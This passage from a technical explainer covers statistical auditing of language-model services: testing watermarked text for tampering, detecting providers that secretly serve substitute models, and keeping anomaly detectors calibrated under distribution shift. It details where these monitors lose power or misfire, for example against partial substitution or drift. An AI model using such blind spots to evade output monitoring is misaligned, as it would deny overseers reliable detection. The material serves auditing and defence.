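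The false-alarm rate now depends on how intact marked text scores, which depends on the token probabilities. If the model always chose between two equally likely tokens, the average score for 50 tokens would be 75. If it always chose between ten, the average would be 146, with a standard deviation of about 9, and a score of 75 would be overwhelming evidence of tampering. The key no longer removes the unknown text distribution from the null, so the verifier must again test against a distribution that is only approximately known.

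A verifier who has the key, the weights and the prompt can treat the key as a recorded seed and replay the answer, as in Token-DiFR. An edited token would then usually show up as a mismatch.

If the verifier can only estimate the probabilities, perhaps because the prompt is missing, it can still use the race as a test. The winning clock's time is (−log R)/p, where p is the probability of the token in the text. The rates of all the clocks add up to 1, so the winning time has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, however the model divides probability among the tokens. In intact text, the total time for n tokens therefore has a Gamma distribution. A token that an editor inserted didn't win a race, and its average time is 1/p, so an unusually large total suggests tampering.

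This test is very sensitive to errors in p. If the verifier underestimates every probability by 10%, all the times are 11% too long. A test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% then raises a false alarm on about 85% of intact 1,000-token texts.

A verifier can avoid estimating p by assuming only an upper limit on it. If no token had a probability above 50%, each R in intact text tends to be at least as high as the larger of two uniform numbers. Under this composite null, intact text of 50 tokens scores at least 75 on average, and flagging scores below about 58 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1%. In the least favourable case, where every choice was between two equally likely tokens, the test catches the change about 87% of the time if all the text was replaced, but only about 5% of the time if one token in five was.

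Even a limit of 50% is unrealistic for most text. When Karvonen and colleagues replayed answers with the wrong seed, 76–85% of tokens still matched, which suggests that the models were nearly certain of most tokens. Without an upper limit, the null includes text in which the model was certain of every token. Such text has the same score distribution as unmarked text, so a test that uses only R can't flag a completely rewritten answer more often than its false-alarm rate.

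## Auditing text-only services that may be configured in many legitimate ways

Most customers of a language model send prompts to an API and get text back. They don't have a seed, a key or access to the model's probabilities, so if the provider answers some requests with a cheaper model than the one it advertises, they can look for evidence only in the text.

But the text that honest providers return also differs. They choose the sampling temperature and the filters that exclude unlikely tokens. Some also penalise repetition, add a system prompt (standing instructions that the customer doesn't see) or store the weights at lower precision. Providers usually don't document these choices. The null hypothesis is therefore composite, and a tolerance of ε around a single reference would have to be very wide to cover every honest configuration, because even a modest change in temperature greatly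 alters the probabilities of long answers.

### Two tests against one reference

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the audit as a comparison of two samples. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets of answers:

MMD = average similarity within the trusted sample + average similarity within the API sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

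The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token, or the same character if the API returns plain text. Suppose each answer is a single word, "yes" or "no". The trusted copy outputs "yes" 60% of the time, and the API returns "yes" 50% of the time. Two trusted answers then match with probability 0.52, two API answers match with probability 0.50, and a trusted answer matches an API answer with probability 0.50. The MMD is 0.52 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02. It would be zero if the two frequencies were equal.

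For longer answers, this MMD adds up the differences at each position separately, so it ignores which words occur together. If one model writes "hot tea" or "cold milk" with equal probability, and another writes "hot milk" or "cold tea" with equal probability, the MMD between them is zero. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because measures that can detect every difference need many more samples.

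The auditor can get a p-value by shuffling the answers between the two samples many times and counting how often the shuffled MMD is at least as large as the real one. If the API and the trusted copy have the same distribution, the answers to each prompt are exchangeable, so the false-alarm rate is at most α. With 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt and α = 5%, the median power against lower precision and watermarking was 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (each being one model as served by one provider) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and flagged 11.

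Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one API answer per prompt. The auditor also generates 100 answers to each prompt with the trusted copy. Each answer gets a score based on how highly the trusted model ranked its tokens: the average logarithm of their ranks, which is zero if every token was the model's first choice. The API answer's position among the local answers is

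r = (number of lower local scores + U × number of equal local scores)/100,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. In effect, each prompt has its own calibration set of 100 answers. If the API serves the trusted distribution, r is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. The auditor checks this over n prompts by sorting the values of r and computing the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

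1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²,

which compares the i-th smallest value with the place it would have if the values were perfectly evenly spaced. A large total is evidence against the null.

The rank test usually had more power than the MMD test for the same number of API requests. When Zhu and colleagues replaced a growing share of Gemma-2-9B's answers with those of a 4-bit copy, the rank test's power, averaged over shares from 0 to 100%, was 0.39, compared with 0.21 for the MMD test. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral. Karvonen and colleagues note that both tests check only whether answers fit a distribution, whereas seed replay checks the individual draw.

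### How an honest provider can fail

The false-alarm guarantee for both tests holds only for a provider that matches the reference exactly, including its sampling settings. If an honest provider uses a higher temperature, its answers contain more low-ranked tokens, and the values of r cluster near 1. With enough prompts, the rank test will flag that provider.

Even small technical differences can raise the false-alarm rate. Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two kinds of Nvidia chip and tested one against the other at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The rank test raised an alarm in 6–9% of trials, depending on the model, and the MMD test in 8–14%. One hosting service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. The MMD test flagged this service in every trial, and in 21% of trials after the researchers restored the space.

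One of the endpoints that Gao and colleagues flagged, run by Perplexity, was as far from the Llama reference as a completely different model. Its answers varied less than the reference's, but a lower temperature or a stricter filter would also reduce variation. The researchers requested a temperature of 1, but a customer can't verify that a provider used it.

Results for another provider, Together AI, conflict. Its endpoints passed every test that Gao and colleagues ran. (Gao's co-author Percy Liang co-founded the company, as the paper discloses.) *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the MMD between instances of the same model can be large even at a reputable provider such as Together, and concludes that differences in serving software can produce false results. It also reports that the test's power to detect quantized versions of smaller models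 stayed below 0.2.

Collecting more data makes false alarms of this kind more likely, because a test can detect smaller differences in a larger sample. *Testing for LLM response differences* (Acharyya, Priebe and Helm, 2025) shows this for prompt changes that don't affect meaning, such as adding dots to a name. Suppose a trivial rewording raises the frequency of "yes" from 50% to 52%. A test of equal frequencies at α = 5% would flag the change about 6% of the time with 100 answers to each version, but about 81% of the time with 10,000. The distributions do differ, so the alarm is statistically correct, but the user considers both versions normal.

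Acharyya and colleagues therefore define the null as the set of answer distributions produced by a user-supplied list of equivalent prompts. As the sample grows, their test's false-alarm rate is at most α in the limit (asymptotic validity) and its power approaches 1 (consistency). The guarantee depends on the user correctly judging which prompts are equivalent.

Another way to ignore trivial changes is to compare meanings instead of words. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, measures the similarity of pairs of answers, and uses shuffling to test whether a changed prompt alters those similarities. Two phrasings of the same medical recommendation then count as nearly identical. But the null hypothesis is still that the two prompts produce exactly the same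 distribution, so the test can still detect a trivial shift in meaning if the sample is large enough.

### What a wider null costs

An auditor can avoid these false alarms by listing the legitimate configurations and flagging a provider only if it differs from all of them. Gao and colleagues did this for 32-bit and 16-bit numerical precision, running one test against each and flagging an endpoint only if both p-values were below α. If the provider uses one of the two, the test against that precision rejects with probability at most α, so the probability that both tests reject is also at most α. Gao and colleagues note that this rule may reduce power.

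The loss can be severe when configurations differ a lot. Suppose an auditor counts "odd" answers in a batch of 200. Honest answers are odd 2% of the time with the default settings and 8% of the time at a higher temperature. If a provider using the default settings sends a tenth of its requests to a substitute model that gives odd answers half the time, its overall rate rises to 6.8%.

If only the default settings count as normal, the auditor can keep the false-alarm rate at 5% by raising an alarm at more than 7 odd answers. This catches the substitution 97% of the time, but it also flags 99% of honest batches at the higher temperature. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% for both settings, the auditor must allow up to 23 odd answers, which catches the substitution only about 0.5% of the time.

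### Fitting the temperature first

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to remove the effect of legitimate settings before counting odd answers, in a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies called *API-TAIL*. They reason that a provider's settings shift the whole batch of answers, while partial substitution adds a few answers that look strange at any temperature.

The auditor needs the weights of the advertised model. For each returned answer, the auditor runs the text through the model and computes three quantities at every position, for a given temperature T:

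- the surprisal s, which is −log of the probability of the token that appeared
- the entropy H, or expected surprisal
- the variance σ² of the surprisal.

The answer's score is its standardized excess surprisal:

z(T) = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²).

If the model really produced the answer at temperature T, z has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. The auditor doesn't know T, so the method tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and picks the one at which the scores in the batch add up to nearly zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3:

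K = number of answers with z > 3.

Fitting the temperature reduces the number of honest answers with high z-scores, as a simplified example shows. Suppose every token is a choice between a likely word (90%) and an unlikely one (10%). A 30-token answer contains three unlikely words on average, and z exceeds 3 if it contains eight or more. This happens in 0.8% of answers, or about 1.6 in a batch of 200. Suppose an honest provider then uses a temperature of 1.3, which raises the probability of the unlikely word to 15.6%. If the auditor assumes a temperature of 1, about 17 answers in the batch will score above 3. If the auditor uses the correct temperature, an answer needs at least eleven unlikely words to score above 3, and on average fewer than one answer per batch has that many.

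To set the threshold, the auditor lists the legitimate configurations, runs the model under each one, and simulates many honest audits. For each configuration, the auditor finds the 95th percentile of K, which at most 5% of honest audits exceed. The threshold is the largest of these percentiles, and the auditor flags the provider if K is higher. Apart from simulation error, the false-alarm rate is then at most 5% under every configuration on the list.

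### Results on real providers

Mei and colleagues tested the method on two models with public weights, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They used either answers of up to 30 tokens at a requested temperature of 0.5 or answers of up to 400 tokens with the provider's default settings. Their lists contained 16 to 19 configurations. The false-alarm rates come from 26 real endpoints that they classified as honest from documentation and a short check. The power figures come from simulated providers that answered 10% of requests with a closely related model.

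| Setting | Highest false-alarm rate at any honest endpoint | Power with 200 requests | Power with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short answers | 3.5% | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, long answers | 0.2% | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Gemma, short answers | 0.3% | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma, long answers | 6.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without the fitted temperature, power fell to zero in three of the four settings because the threshold had to cover every legitimate temperature. With short answers, the rank test and the MMD test also had zero power against 10% substitution when Mei and colleagues calibrated them on the same list. These results fit the argument that a wide null can make a test useless, but the company adapted the competing tests itself.

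Fitting the temperature also hides some of the evidence of substitution. In the setting with short Qwen answers, 10% substitution raised the average fitted temperature from 0.50 to 0.57, and the higher temperature makes the substitute's answers look less unusual.

Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised Qwen model, went almost completely undetected as a substitute when its long answers came from its developer's own platform. The power against 10% substitution was zero with both 200 and 400 requests, and even when the substitute answered a quarter of all requests, the power was at most 0.07. When the same model came from another company, the power was 0.69. The two companies' default settings may explain the difference.

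The method guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, but only for configurations on the list. One honest Gemma endpoint had a rate of 6.9%, which was still within the 10% that Mei and colleagues had set as acceptable. Another provider states that it adds its own system prompt, which was not on the list, although a default system prompt was. The method flagged this provider in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

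Drawing up the list also required prior knowledge of the service. Mei and colleagues knew from an earlier study that the Qwen developer's own endpoint penalizes repetition, so they included five configurations with such penalties. When they removed those five configurations, the false-alarm rate for that endpoint rose to 27% on short answers. An auditor who didn't know about the penalties could have wrongly accused the developer of not serving its own model.

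### Testing for change since a baseline

An auditor who only wants to know whether a service has changed needs neither the weights nor a list of configurations. The auditor can compare the service's current outputs with its earlier ones, treating whatever settings it had then as normal. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) do this in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* with B3IT, a method that uses only the first token of each answer.

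B3IT uses prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable first token. Suppose two tokens have equal logits, so each appears half the time, and a small change to the model raises one token's logit by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises to only 50.25%, but at a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change becomes easy to detect if there is a tie, and nearly impossible to detect if a single token is most probable.

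The auditor finds these prompts by trial and error, sending each candidate three times at the lowest available temperature and keeping those that produce more than one first token. This procedure keeps a prompt with two equally likely first tokens 75% of the time. On most of the commercial APIs that Chauvin and colleagues tested, finding enough prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests. Later checks are cheap, and the method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

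The test assumes that repeated requests are independent and that the tied tokens are equally likely. If a prompt had two tied tokens and ten later requests all return the same one, the tie is probably gone, because an intact tie would produce this result only 0.2% of the time. An auditor who tracks many such prompts has to use a stricter threshold for each one to control the overall false-alarm rate.

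Routine maintenance can trigger a B3IT alarm, because Chauvin and colleagues count new chips, compiler settings and system prompts as changes. An alarm therefore doesn't imply that the provider has substituted another model. If the provider was already serving the wrong model when the auditor recorded the baseline, the test will treat that model as normal.

### Estimating the share of substituted answers

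*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method for estimating what fraction of requests a provider sends to a model other than the advertised one. IRIS prompts the service for random numbers or short random strings. Language models are poor at producing randomness, and each has its own biases, so a classifier trained on answers from known models can score how unusual a new answer would be for the advertised model.

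The auditor calls an answer a "tell" if its score is above a threshold. Let a be the share of tells among answers from the advertised model, q the share among answers from the substitute, and ε the fraction of requests that go to the substitute. The expected share of tells is then f = (1 − ε)a + εq, which gives

ε = (f − a)/(q − a).

For example, if a = 2%, q = 60% and 15 of 80 answers are tells, f is 18.75% and the estimate of ε is about 29%. If the substitute is unknown, the auditor can set q to its maximum of 100%, which lowers the estimate to about 17%.

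The number of requests needed depends on how rare tells are in honest answers. If they almost never occur, one tell is enough to raise an alarm, and the auditor needs about log(1/δ)/(εq) requests for a miss rate of δ. With ε = 10%, q = 60% and δ = 5%, that is about 50 requests, and halving ε doubles the number. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% over those 50 requests, tells must appear in at most about 0.1% of honest answers. Confirming that with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trusted answers with no tells. If the two models' answers overlap too much, the number of requests grows like 1/ε² instead, so halving ε quadruples it.

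Zhang and colleagues tested 17 commercial models by simulating providers that sent 30% of requests to a substitute model. With 80 requests, the average power was 0.85 and the false-alarm rate was 1.7%. These figures cover 218 of the 272 possible pairs of models. The researchers excluded the other 54, including pairs of closely related models, because the models' answers were too hard to tell apart.

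IRIS is not meant to detect temperature changes, on the grounds that a provider doesn't profit from them, and it responded to them only weakly in a test. It is more sensitive to other legitimate differences. When Zhang and colleagues compared providers serving the same public model, IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to real differences in precision and low-level software. A customer who accepts those differences would consider these false alarms.

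### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, look for a feature of the text that stays the same across legitimate configurations. They use obscure factual questions with numerical answers, chosen so that the advertised model gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong. Common facts don't distinguish models because every model knows them, and on very obscure facts a model's answers vary between attempts. Some questions between these extremes get a consistent answer from one model but often different answers from others.

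The auditor needs access to an official endpoint for the advertised model, but not the weights. The procedure has three steps:

1. Ask the official endpoint for candidate questions, repeat them under different prompts and sampling settings, and keep those with stable answers.
2. Ask the official endpoint the remaining questions again, count how often it disagrees with its recorded answers, and compute a 99% upper confidence bound p₀ on that rate.
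3. Put the questions to the suspect endpoint, and flag it if its number of disagreements would have a probability below 5% at a disagreement rate of p₀.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the first step produced 681 questions, and the official endpoint's own answers differed on 4.3% of them. This gives a bound p₀ of about 6.4%, so the test flags a suspect endpoint only if its answers differ on at least about 8% of the questions. If the questions behave like independent trials with the same error rate, the total false-alarm probability is at most about 6%, with 5% from the test and 1% from the bound.

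Fang and colleagues tested 16 commercial endpoints against each other. They counted only substitutions by a model in the same price range or cheaper, and the method detected all 155 of them. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of an endpoint against itself, or in 28 further tests with newer models. Zero alarms in 44 independent tests is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 6.6%, at 95% confidence.

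They also varied the system prompt, the temperature and the reference material supplied with the question, testing six combinations on five models. In these 30 trials, KBF raised no false alarms, the MMD test raised 29 and IRIS raised 6. KBF also detected all 60 substitutions. As with API-TAIL, the researchers ran the competing methods themselves and had to adapt them to the task.

An audit costs about $0.24 for Opus 4.6 and about $0.67 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, not counting the preparation of the questions. KBF is less sensitive to partial substitution than to full replacement. Across eight pairs of models, two rounds of questions reached 95% power only when the provider diverted at least 15–34% of requests to a budget model, or at least 22–55% to a model of similar class.

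In a survey of six companies that resell access to other firms' models, KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. Six of the seven were advertised as Claude models. Fang and colleagues say that finding the cause would take independent evidence.

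## How distribution shift changes false-alarm guarantees

An operator calibrates a detector on past outputs and then applies it to new ones. Normal outputs may change in between, because users start asking for different things or engineers update the system. A change in the distribution of normal outputs, from P at calibration to Q in deployment, is called distribution shift. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% under P can have a much higher rate under Q.

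### Changes in prompts and changes in responses

In a covariate shift, users send different prompts, but the model answers any given prompt as it did before. In a concept shift, the model responds differently to the same prompts. A concept shift may be legitimate, as when a provider adds a new system prompt, or it may be the anomaly the detector should catch, such as a substituted model.

The outputs alone may not show whether the prompts or the model changed. Suppose a model refuses 2% of ordinary prompts and 42% of sensitive ones, and 5% of prompts are sensitive, so it refuses 4% of all prompts. If the share of sensitive prompts rises to 20%, the overall refusal rate rises to 10%. A bug that makes the model refuse 8.3% of ordinary prompts would also raise the overall rate to 10%, with no change in what users ask, so a monitor that records only refusals could not distinguish the two cases.

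An operator who also logs the prompts can compare refusal rates within each category, and only the bug changes those. But a newly approved safety instruction could also make the model refuse 8.3% of ordinary prompts. The prompts and answers would then look the same as with the bug, so the operator would need outside information, such as a record of approved changes, to tell the two apart.

The operator therefore has to decide which changes count as normal. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) describes one way to do this. Its null hypothesis allows the distribution of some observed features to change, and a test flags cases where the relationship between those features and the rest of the data has changed. If the features are prompts, the test allows for a new mix of prompts and flags changes in how the model answers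 them.

### Additive and multiplicative bounds

Once the operator has set the threshold, "a normal output scores above it" is an event, and its probabilities under P and Q can differ by at most the total variation distance (TV). Therefore

false-alarm rate in deployment ≤ false-alarm rate at calibration + TV(P, Q).

A conformal detector's threshold depends on the calibration set, but the inequality holds for every calibration set and so also holds on average. Correia and Louizos (2025) derive the bound in this form in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*.

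With a total variation (TV) distance of 0.03, a calibrated false-alarm rate of 1% can rise to at most 4%. A rate of 0.01% can rise to at most 3.01%, about 300 times the intended rate. This worst case occurs when the shift moves 3% of outputs from below the threshold to above it. The bound therefore cannot guarantee a rate below 3%, however high the threshold.

The bound also holds with the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions of anomaly scores, which is never larger than the TV between the output distributions and may be much smaller. If users switch from asking about football to asking about cooking, almost every answer changes, but the distribution of a score that measures malformed tool calls may not. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) stresses this advantage of working with scores.

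Detectors that test batches are more exposed to shift, because the TV distance between two batches of N independent outputs can be up to N times the distance between single outputs. For example, the *API-TAIL* test, calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate, flagged a provider with an unlisted system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers. If that provider was otherwise honest, the TV distance between its batches and those of some listed configuration was at least 0.74. With 200 answers per batch, a distance of about 0.004 per answer could in principle produce a gap that large.

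A different kind of limit on the shift gives a better bound at low false-alarm rates. Suppose no output is more than B times as probable under Q as under P. Adding up the probabilities of all outputs above the threshold gives

false-alarm rate in deployment ≤ B × false-alarm rate at calibration.

| Calibrated rate | Highest deployed rate, TV of 0.03 | Highest deployed rate, B = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3% |
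| 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.01% | 3.01% | 0.03% |

With B = 3, an operator who wants a false-alarm rate of at most 1% in deployment can calibrate the detector at 0.33%, though this reduces its power.

B is hard to justify because it must hold for every possible output, including very rare ones. If some type of answer never appears among 10,000 calibration outputs, the 95% confidence interval for its frequency under P runs from zero to about 0.03%. If that type makes up 1% of deployment outputs, the ratio is at least 33 and may be infinite.

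Knowing how the traffic has changed can give a bound on the ratio that samples can't. If only the distribution of prompts changes, the probability of a response given its prompt cancels out, so the ratio for a prompt-response pair equals the ratio for the prompt. Suppose coding prompts rise from 10% of traffic to 30% and chat prompts fall from 90% to 70%, while the mix within each category stays the same. The ratio is 3 for coding prompts and about 0.78 for chat prompts, so B = 3.

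How far the false-alarm rate can rise also depends on whether the unfamiliar outputs are in the calibration set or in deployment. Suppose 3% of calibration outputs come from a product the company has since closed, and the other 97% match deployment exactly. B is then 1/0.97, or about 1.03, so a false-alarm rate of 0.01% can rise to at most 0.0103%. Now suppose a new product supplies 3% of deployment outputs and the calibration set contains nothing like them. The TV is again 0.03, but B is infinite and the rate can rise to 3.01%.

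Most real shifts combine a new mix of familiar prompts with a few entirely new ones. If the familiar part has B = 3 and new kinds of prompts make up 0.1% of traffic, a calibrated false-alarm rate of 0.01% can rise to about 0.13%, with more than three-quarters of that coming from the new prompts.

### Weighted conformal p-values

The bound with B allows for the case where every false alarm comes from the category that grew most. Weighted conformal p-values correct for the actual ratios instead. Let w be the density ratio for an output, meaning its probability (or probability density) under Q divided by that under P. When only the prompts have changed, w depends on the prompt alone. With scores arranged so that larger ones are more anomalous, the formula of Jin and Candès becomes

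p = (w of the new output + total w of calibration outputs that score at least as high) / (w of the new output + total w of all calibration outputs).

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

To see why the formula works, we can pool the n calibration outputs with the new one from deployment, remove the labels, and ask which is the new one. If there is no shift, all n + 1 are equally likely. Under shift, each output's chance is proportional to its weight, so a coding answer with w = 3 is three times as likely to be the new one as an answer with w = 1. The p-value is the total chance of all outputs that score at least as high as the new one. The outputs whose own p-value would be at most α are the highest-scoring ones, and their chances add up to at most α, so a normal new output is among them with probability at most α.

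Suppose the calibration set contains 900 chat answers and 99 coding answers, and coding prompts have risen from 10% to 30% of traffic as before. A new coding answer arrives, and two chat answers and seven coding answers from the calibration set score higher. The unweighted p-value is (1 + 9)/1,000, or 1%, so a detector with α = 1% flags the answer. The weighted p-value is

(3 + 2 × 0.78 + 7 × 3) / (3 + 900 × 0.78 + 99 × 3) ≈ 2.6%,

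and the detector lets the answer pass. The correction is justified because a threshold at this score flags about 0.2% of chat answers and 8% of coding answers. That averages to 1% with the old mix of prompts and to 2.6% with the new one.

If the operator knows each prompt's category, a simpler solution is to calibrate each category separately, which Barber and colleagues describe as Mondrian conformal prediction. If the false-alarm rate is 1% for coding and 1% for chat, it is 1% for any mix of the two. Each category needs its own calibration set, and the 99 coding answers here are the fewest that allow an alarm at α = 1%. The method doesn't correct for shifts within a category.

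The usual proof that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate may not apply when a list of flagged outputs is built from weighted p-values. The proof requires a form of positive dependence between p-values, and Jin and Candès show that weighting can destroy this dependence. Their replacement, weighted conformalized selection, calculates for each output how long the list would be if that output were certain to be on it, and uses that length to set the output's threshold. It then randomly prunes the list. This pruning allows them to prove that the false discovery rate stays within its target.

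One experiment used records of about 41,000 marketing calls by a bank, treating the roughly 11% that succeeded as anomalies. The test set was drawn to include more older, married, educated and housed customers than the calibration set, so the weights were known. The false discovery rate stayed within its target. Benjamini-Hochberg made at most five different decisions among about 3,700 test records, so the theoretical problem made little difference in this experiment.

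### When weights are estimated or uneven

Weights are known when the operator caused the shift, for example by including extra coding prompts in the calibration set. Otherwise the operator has to estimate them, for example by training a classifier to tell calibration prompts from deployment prompts, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a prompt a probability g of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is g/(1 − g). *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) presents a software package that estimates weights with this kind of classifier.

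Errors in the estimated weights weaken the guarantee. If every estimated weight is within a factor γ of the true one, the estimated p-value can be too small by a factor of at most γ², so the false-alarm rate is at most γ²α. Errors of up to 20% (γ = 1.2) can raise a rate of 1% to 1.44%. Jin and Candès prove a similar bound for the false discovery rate if the operator estimates the weights from separate data. But γ depends on the prompt with the largest error, and the operator usually cannot measure it.

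The classifier should use only the prompts. If it also uses the responses, and a fault has made garbled answers common in deployment, it will associate garbled answers with deployment and give them large weights. The p-values will then be adjusted for the fault as if it were part of the shift. This can also happen in long conversations, where earlier answers become part of later prompts.

Even correct weights are of little use when a few calibration outputs carry most of the total. Suppose coding prompts rise from 1% of traffic to 50%, and the calibration set has 990 chat answers and nine coding answers. Each coding answer now has a weight of 50, and each chat answer about 0.5. A new coding answer that scores higher than everything in the calibration set gets a p-value of

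50 / (50 + 9 × 50 + 990 × 0.505) = 5%.

At α = 1%, the detector will never flag a coding answer, although half of all answers are coding answers. This calibration set of 999 has an effective sample size of only about 40, using a common measure that divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares.

If the calibration set contains no coding answers, there are none to reweight. Hennhöfer and colleagues state this requirement as an overlap condition, under which every kind of prompt that occurs in deployment must have had a positive probability of appearing at calibration.

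Uneven weights are a bigger problem for batches. *CONFHIT* (Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun, 2026) extends weighted p-values to batches to certify that a set of computer-generated molecules contains at least one with a desired property. They note that the same p-value can test whether a batch contains at least one outlier. The method randomly reshuffles items between the calibration set and the batch, and weights each reshuffle by the product of the density ratios of the items that land in the batch. The p-value is the weighted share of arrangements, including the original, in which the batch scores at least as high as the original batch. Because the density ratios multiply, if every item in one batch of ten has ten times the ratio of every item in another, the first batch's weight is ten billion times larger. They acknowledge that the method depends on accurate density ratios.

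### Gradual drift

When traffic drifts slowly, recent outputs are usually more relevant than old ones, even if nobody can say what has changed. Barber and colleagues give each calibration output a weight between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses in advance, such as 0.99 raised to the power of its age, where age counts outputs. The new output has weight 1, and the p-value is again a weighted rank. If outputs are independent, the false-alarm rate is at most

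α + 2 × Σ w̃ᵢ × TV(output i, new output),

where w̃ᵢ is the weight of calibration output i divided by the total weight, including that of the new output.

The proof compares the real sequence with one in which the new output has swapped places with a calibration output. Each calibration output is chosen for the swap with probability equal to its share of the total weight, and no swap is made with probability equal to the new output's share. The highest-scoring positions carry at most α of the total weight, so the randomly chosen position is one of them with probability at most α. Each swap changes the probability of any event by at most the TV between the original and swapped sequences. The factor of 2 appears because a swap changes the output at two positions.

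The bound holds for any kind of shift, but it is useful only if the outputs with large weights resemble the new one. If there is no shift, all the TV terms are zero and the usual guarantee holds exactly. Errors in estimated density ratios, however, can cause false alarms even when nothing has changed.

If the distribution moves by a total variation distance of at most ε with each output, and past outputs are weighted by ρ raised to the power of their age, the false-alarm rate rises by at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). A smaller ρ lowers this bound, but it also reduces the effective sample size, and the p-value can't fall below 1 − ρ. A detector with a target false-alarm rate of α = 1% therefore needs ρ to be at least 0.99. Keeping the bound on the increase below α as well requires ε to be at most α²/2, which allows almost no drift when α is low. The limit is 0.00005 per output at α = 1% and 0.000000005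 at α = 0.01%.

After a sudden change, the bound on the increase in the false-alarm rate is ρ raised to the number of outputs since the change. With ρ = 0.99, the bound is 37% after 100 outputs and falls below 1% after about 460.

Barber and colleagues tested the method on prediction intervals, ranges that should contain a future value 90% of the time. A value outside its interval corresponds to a false alarm, because in both cases a new score exceeds a threshold computed from earlier scores. For every dataset except the election data, the table compares equal weights with weights of 0.99 raised to the power of each data point's age.

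| Data | Misses with equal weights | Misses with unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, no shift | 10.0% | 9.3% |
| Simulation, two sudden changes | 16.5% | 11.6% |
| Simulation, steady drift | 16.2% | 11.2% |
| Australian electricity, 1996–1999 | 14.8% | 11.0% |
| US election by county, 2020 | 25.7% | 18.0% |

In the election test, counties in the Eastern time zone served as calibration data for the rest of the country, and each one's weight depended on its demographic similarity to the county in question. The shift was large, and weighting removed only about half of the excess.

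This method carries an additional risk in anomaly detection because the most recent outputs get the largest weights and are also the most likely to contain a slowly growing fault. Unless someone checks these outputs before adding them to the calibration set, they can contaminate it and severely reduce detection power.

### Estimating the effect of a shift from samples

Correia and Louizos point out that estimating the TV between P and Q is impractical without knowing the densities. They instead bound the total coverage gap, which is the difference between the error rates under P and Q, averaged over every α from 0 to 1. It is at most

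(highest density of the calibration scores) × (area between the cumulative curves of the scores under P and Q).

A cumulative curve shows the share of scores at or below each value. The area between the curves for P and Q is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the scores under P would have to move to match those under Q. A set of scores from each distribution is enough to estimate it.

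The samples must have known scores, but for the image classifiers that Correia and Louizos study, the score depends on the true label, and the deployment images are unlabelled. The classifier can still compute a score for every possible label, and the true score must lie between the lowest and highest of these. This gives a looser bound that needs no labels. The method then reweights the calibration images to make the bound as small as possible.

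In the experiments, which aimed for a miss rate of 10%, 300 labelled calibration images and 300 unlabelled deployment images were enough for a large improvement. ImageNet-C consists of artificially degraded photographs, and iWildCam of wildlife pictures from different camera traps.

| Images | No correction | Estimated density ratios | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, mild degradation | 21.3% | 16.0% | 7.3% |
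| ImageNet-C, moderate | 41.3% | 28.3% | 10.6% |
| ImageNet-C, severe | 70.2% | 51.8% | 25.3% |
| iWildCam | 20.4% | 19.7% | 14.8% |

The last column uses the lowest and highest scores. Another version had miss rates of 5.2%, 6.5%, 16.0% and 11.8%, but it relies on an assumption that usually, though not always, held in the experiments. Correia and Louizos warn that when there is little or no shift, the correction may do worse than leaving the weights uncorrected.

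Two things limit the method's value for anomaly detection. First, a small average gap over all α doesn't ensure a low false-alarm rate at a small α. If 3% of deployment outputs move above every calibration score, the average gap is only 1.5 percentage points, but a false-alarm rate of 0.01% rises to 3.01%. Second, the missing information is different, because a detector can score every deployed output but doesn't know which are normal. Weights that make the calibration scores match the deployment scores would also match any anomalies among them. An operator with a sample of deployment outputs known to be normal avoids this problem, but could instead use that sample as a new calibration set.

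### Abstaining on unfamiliar outputs

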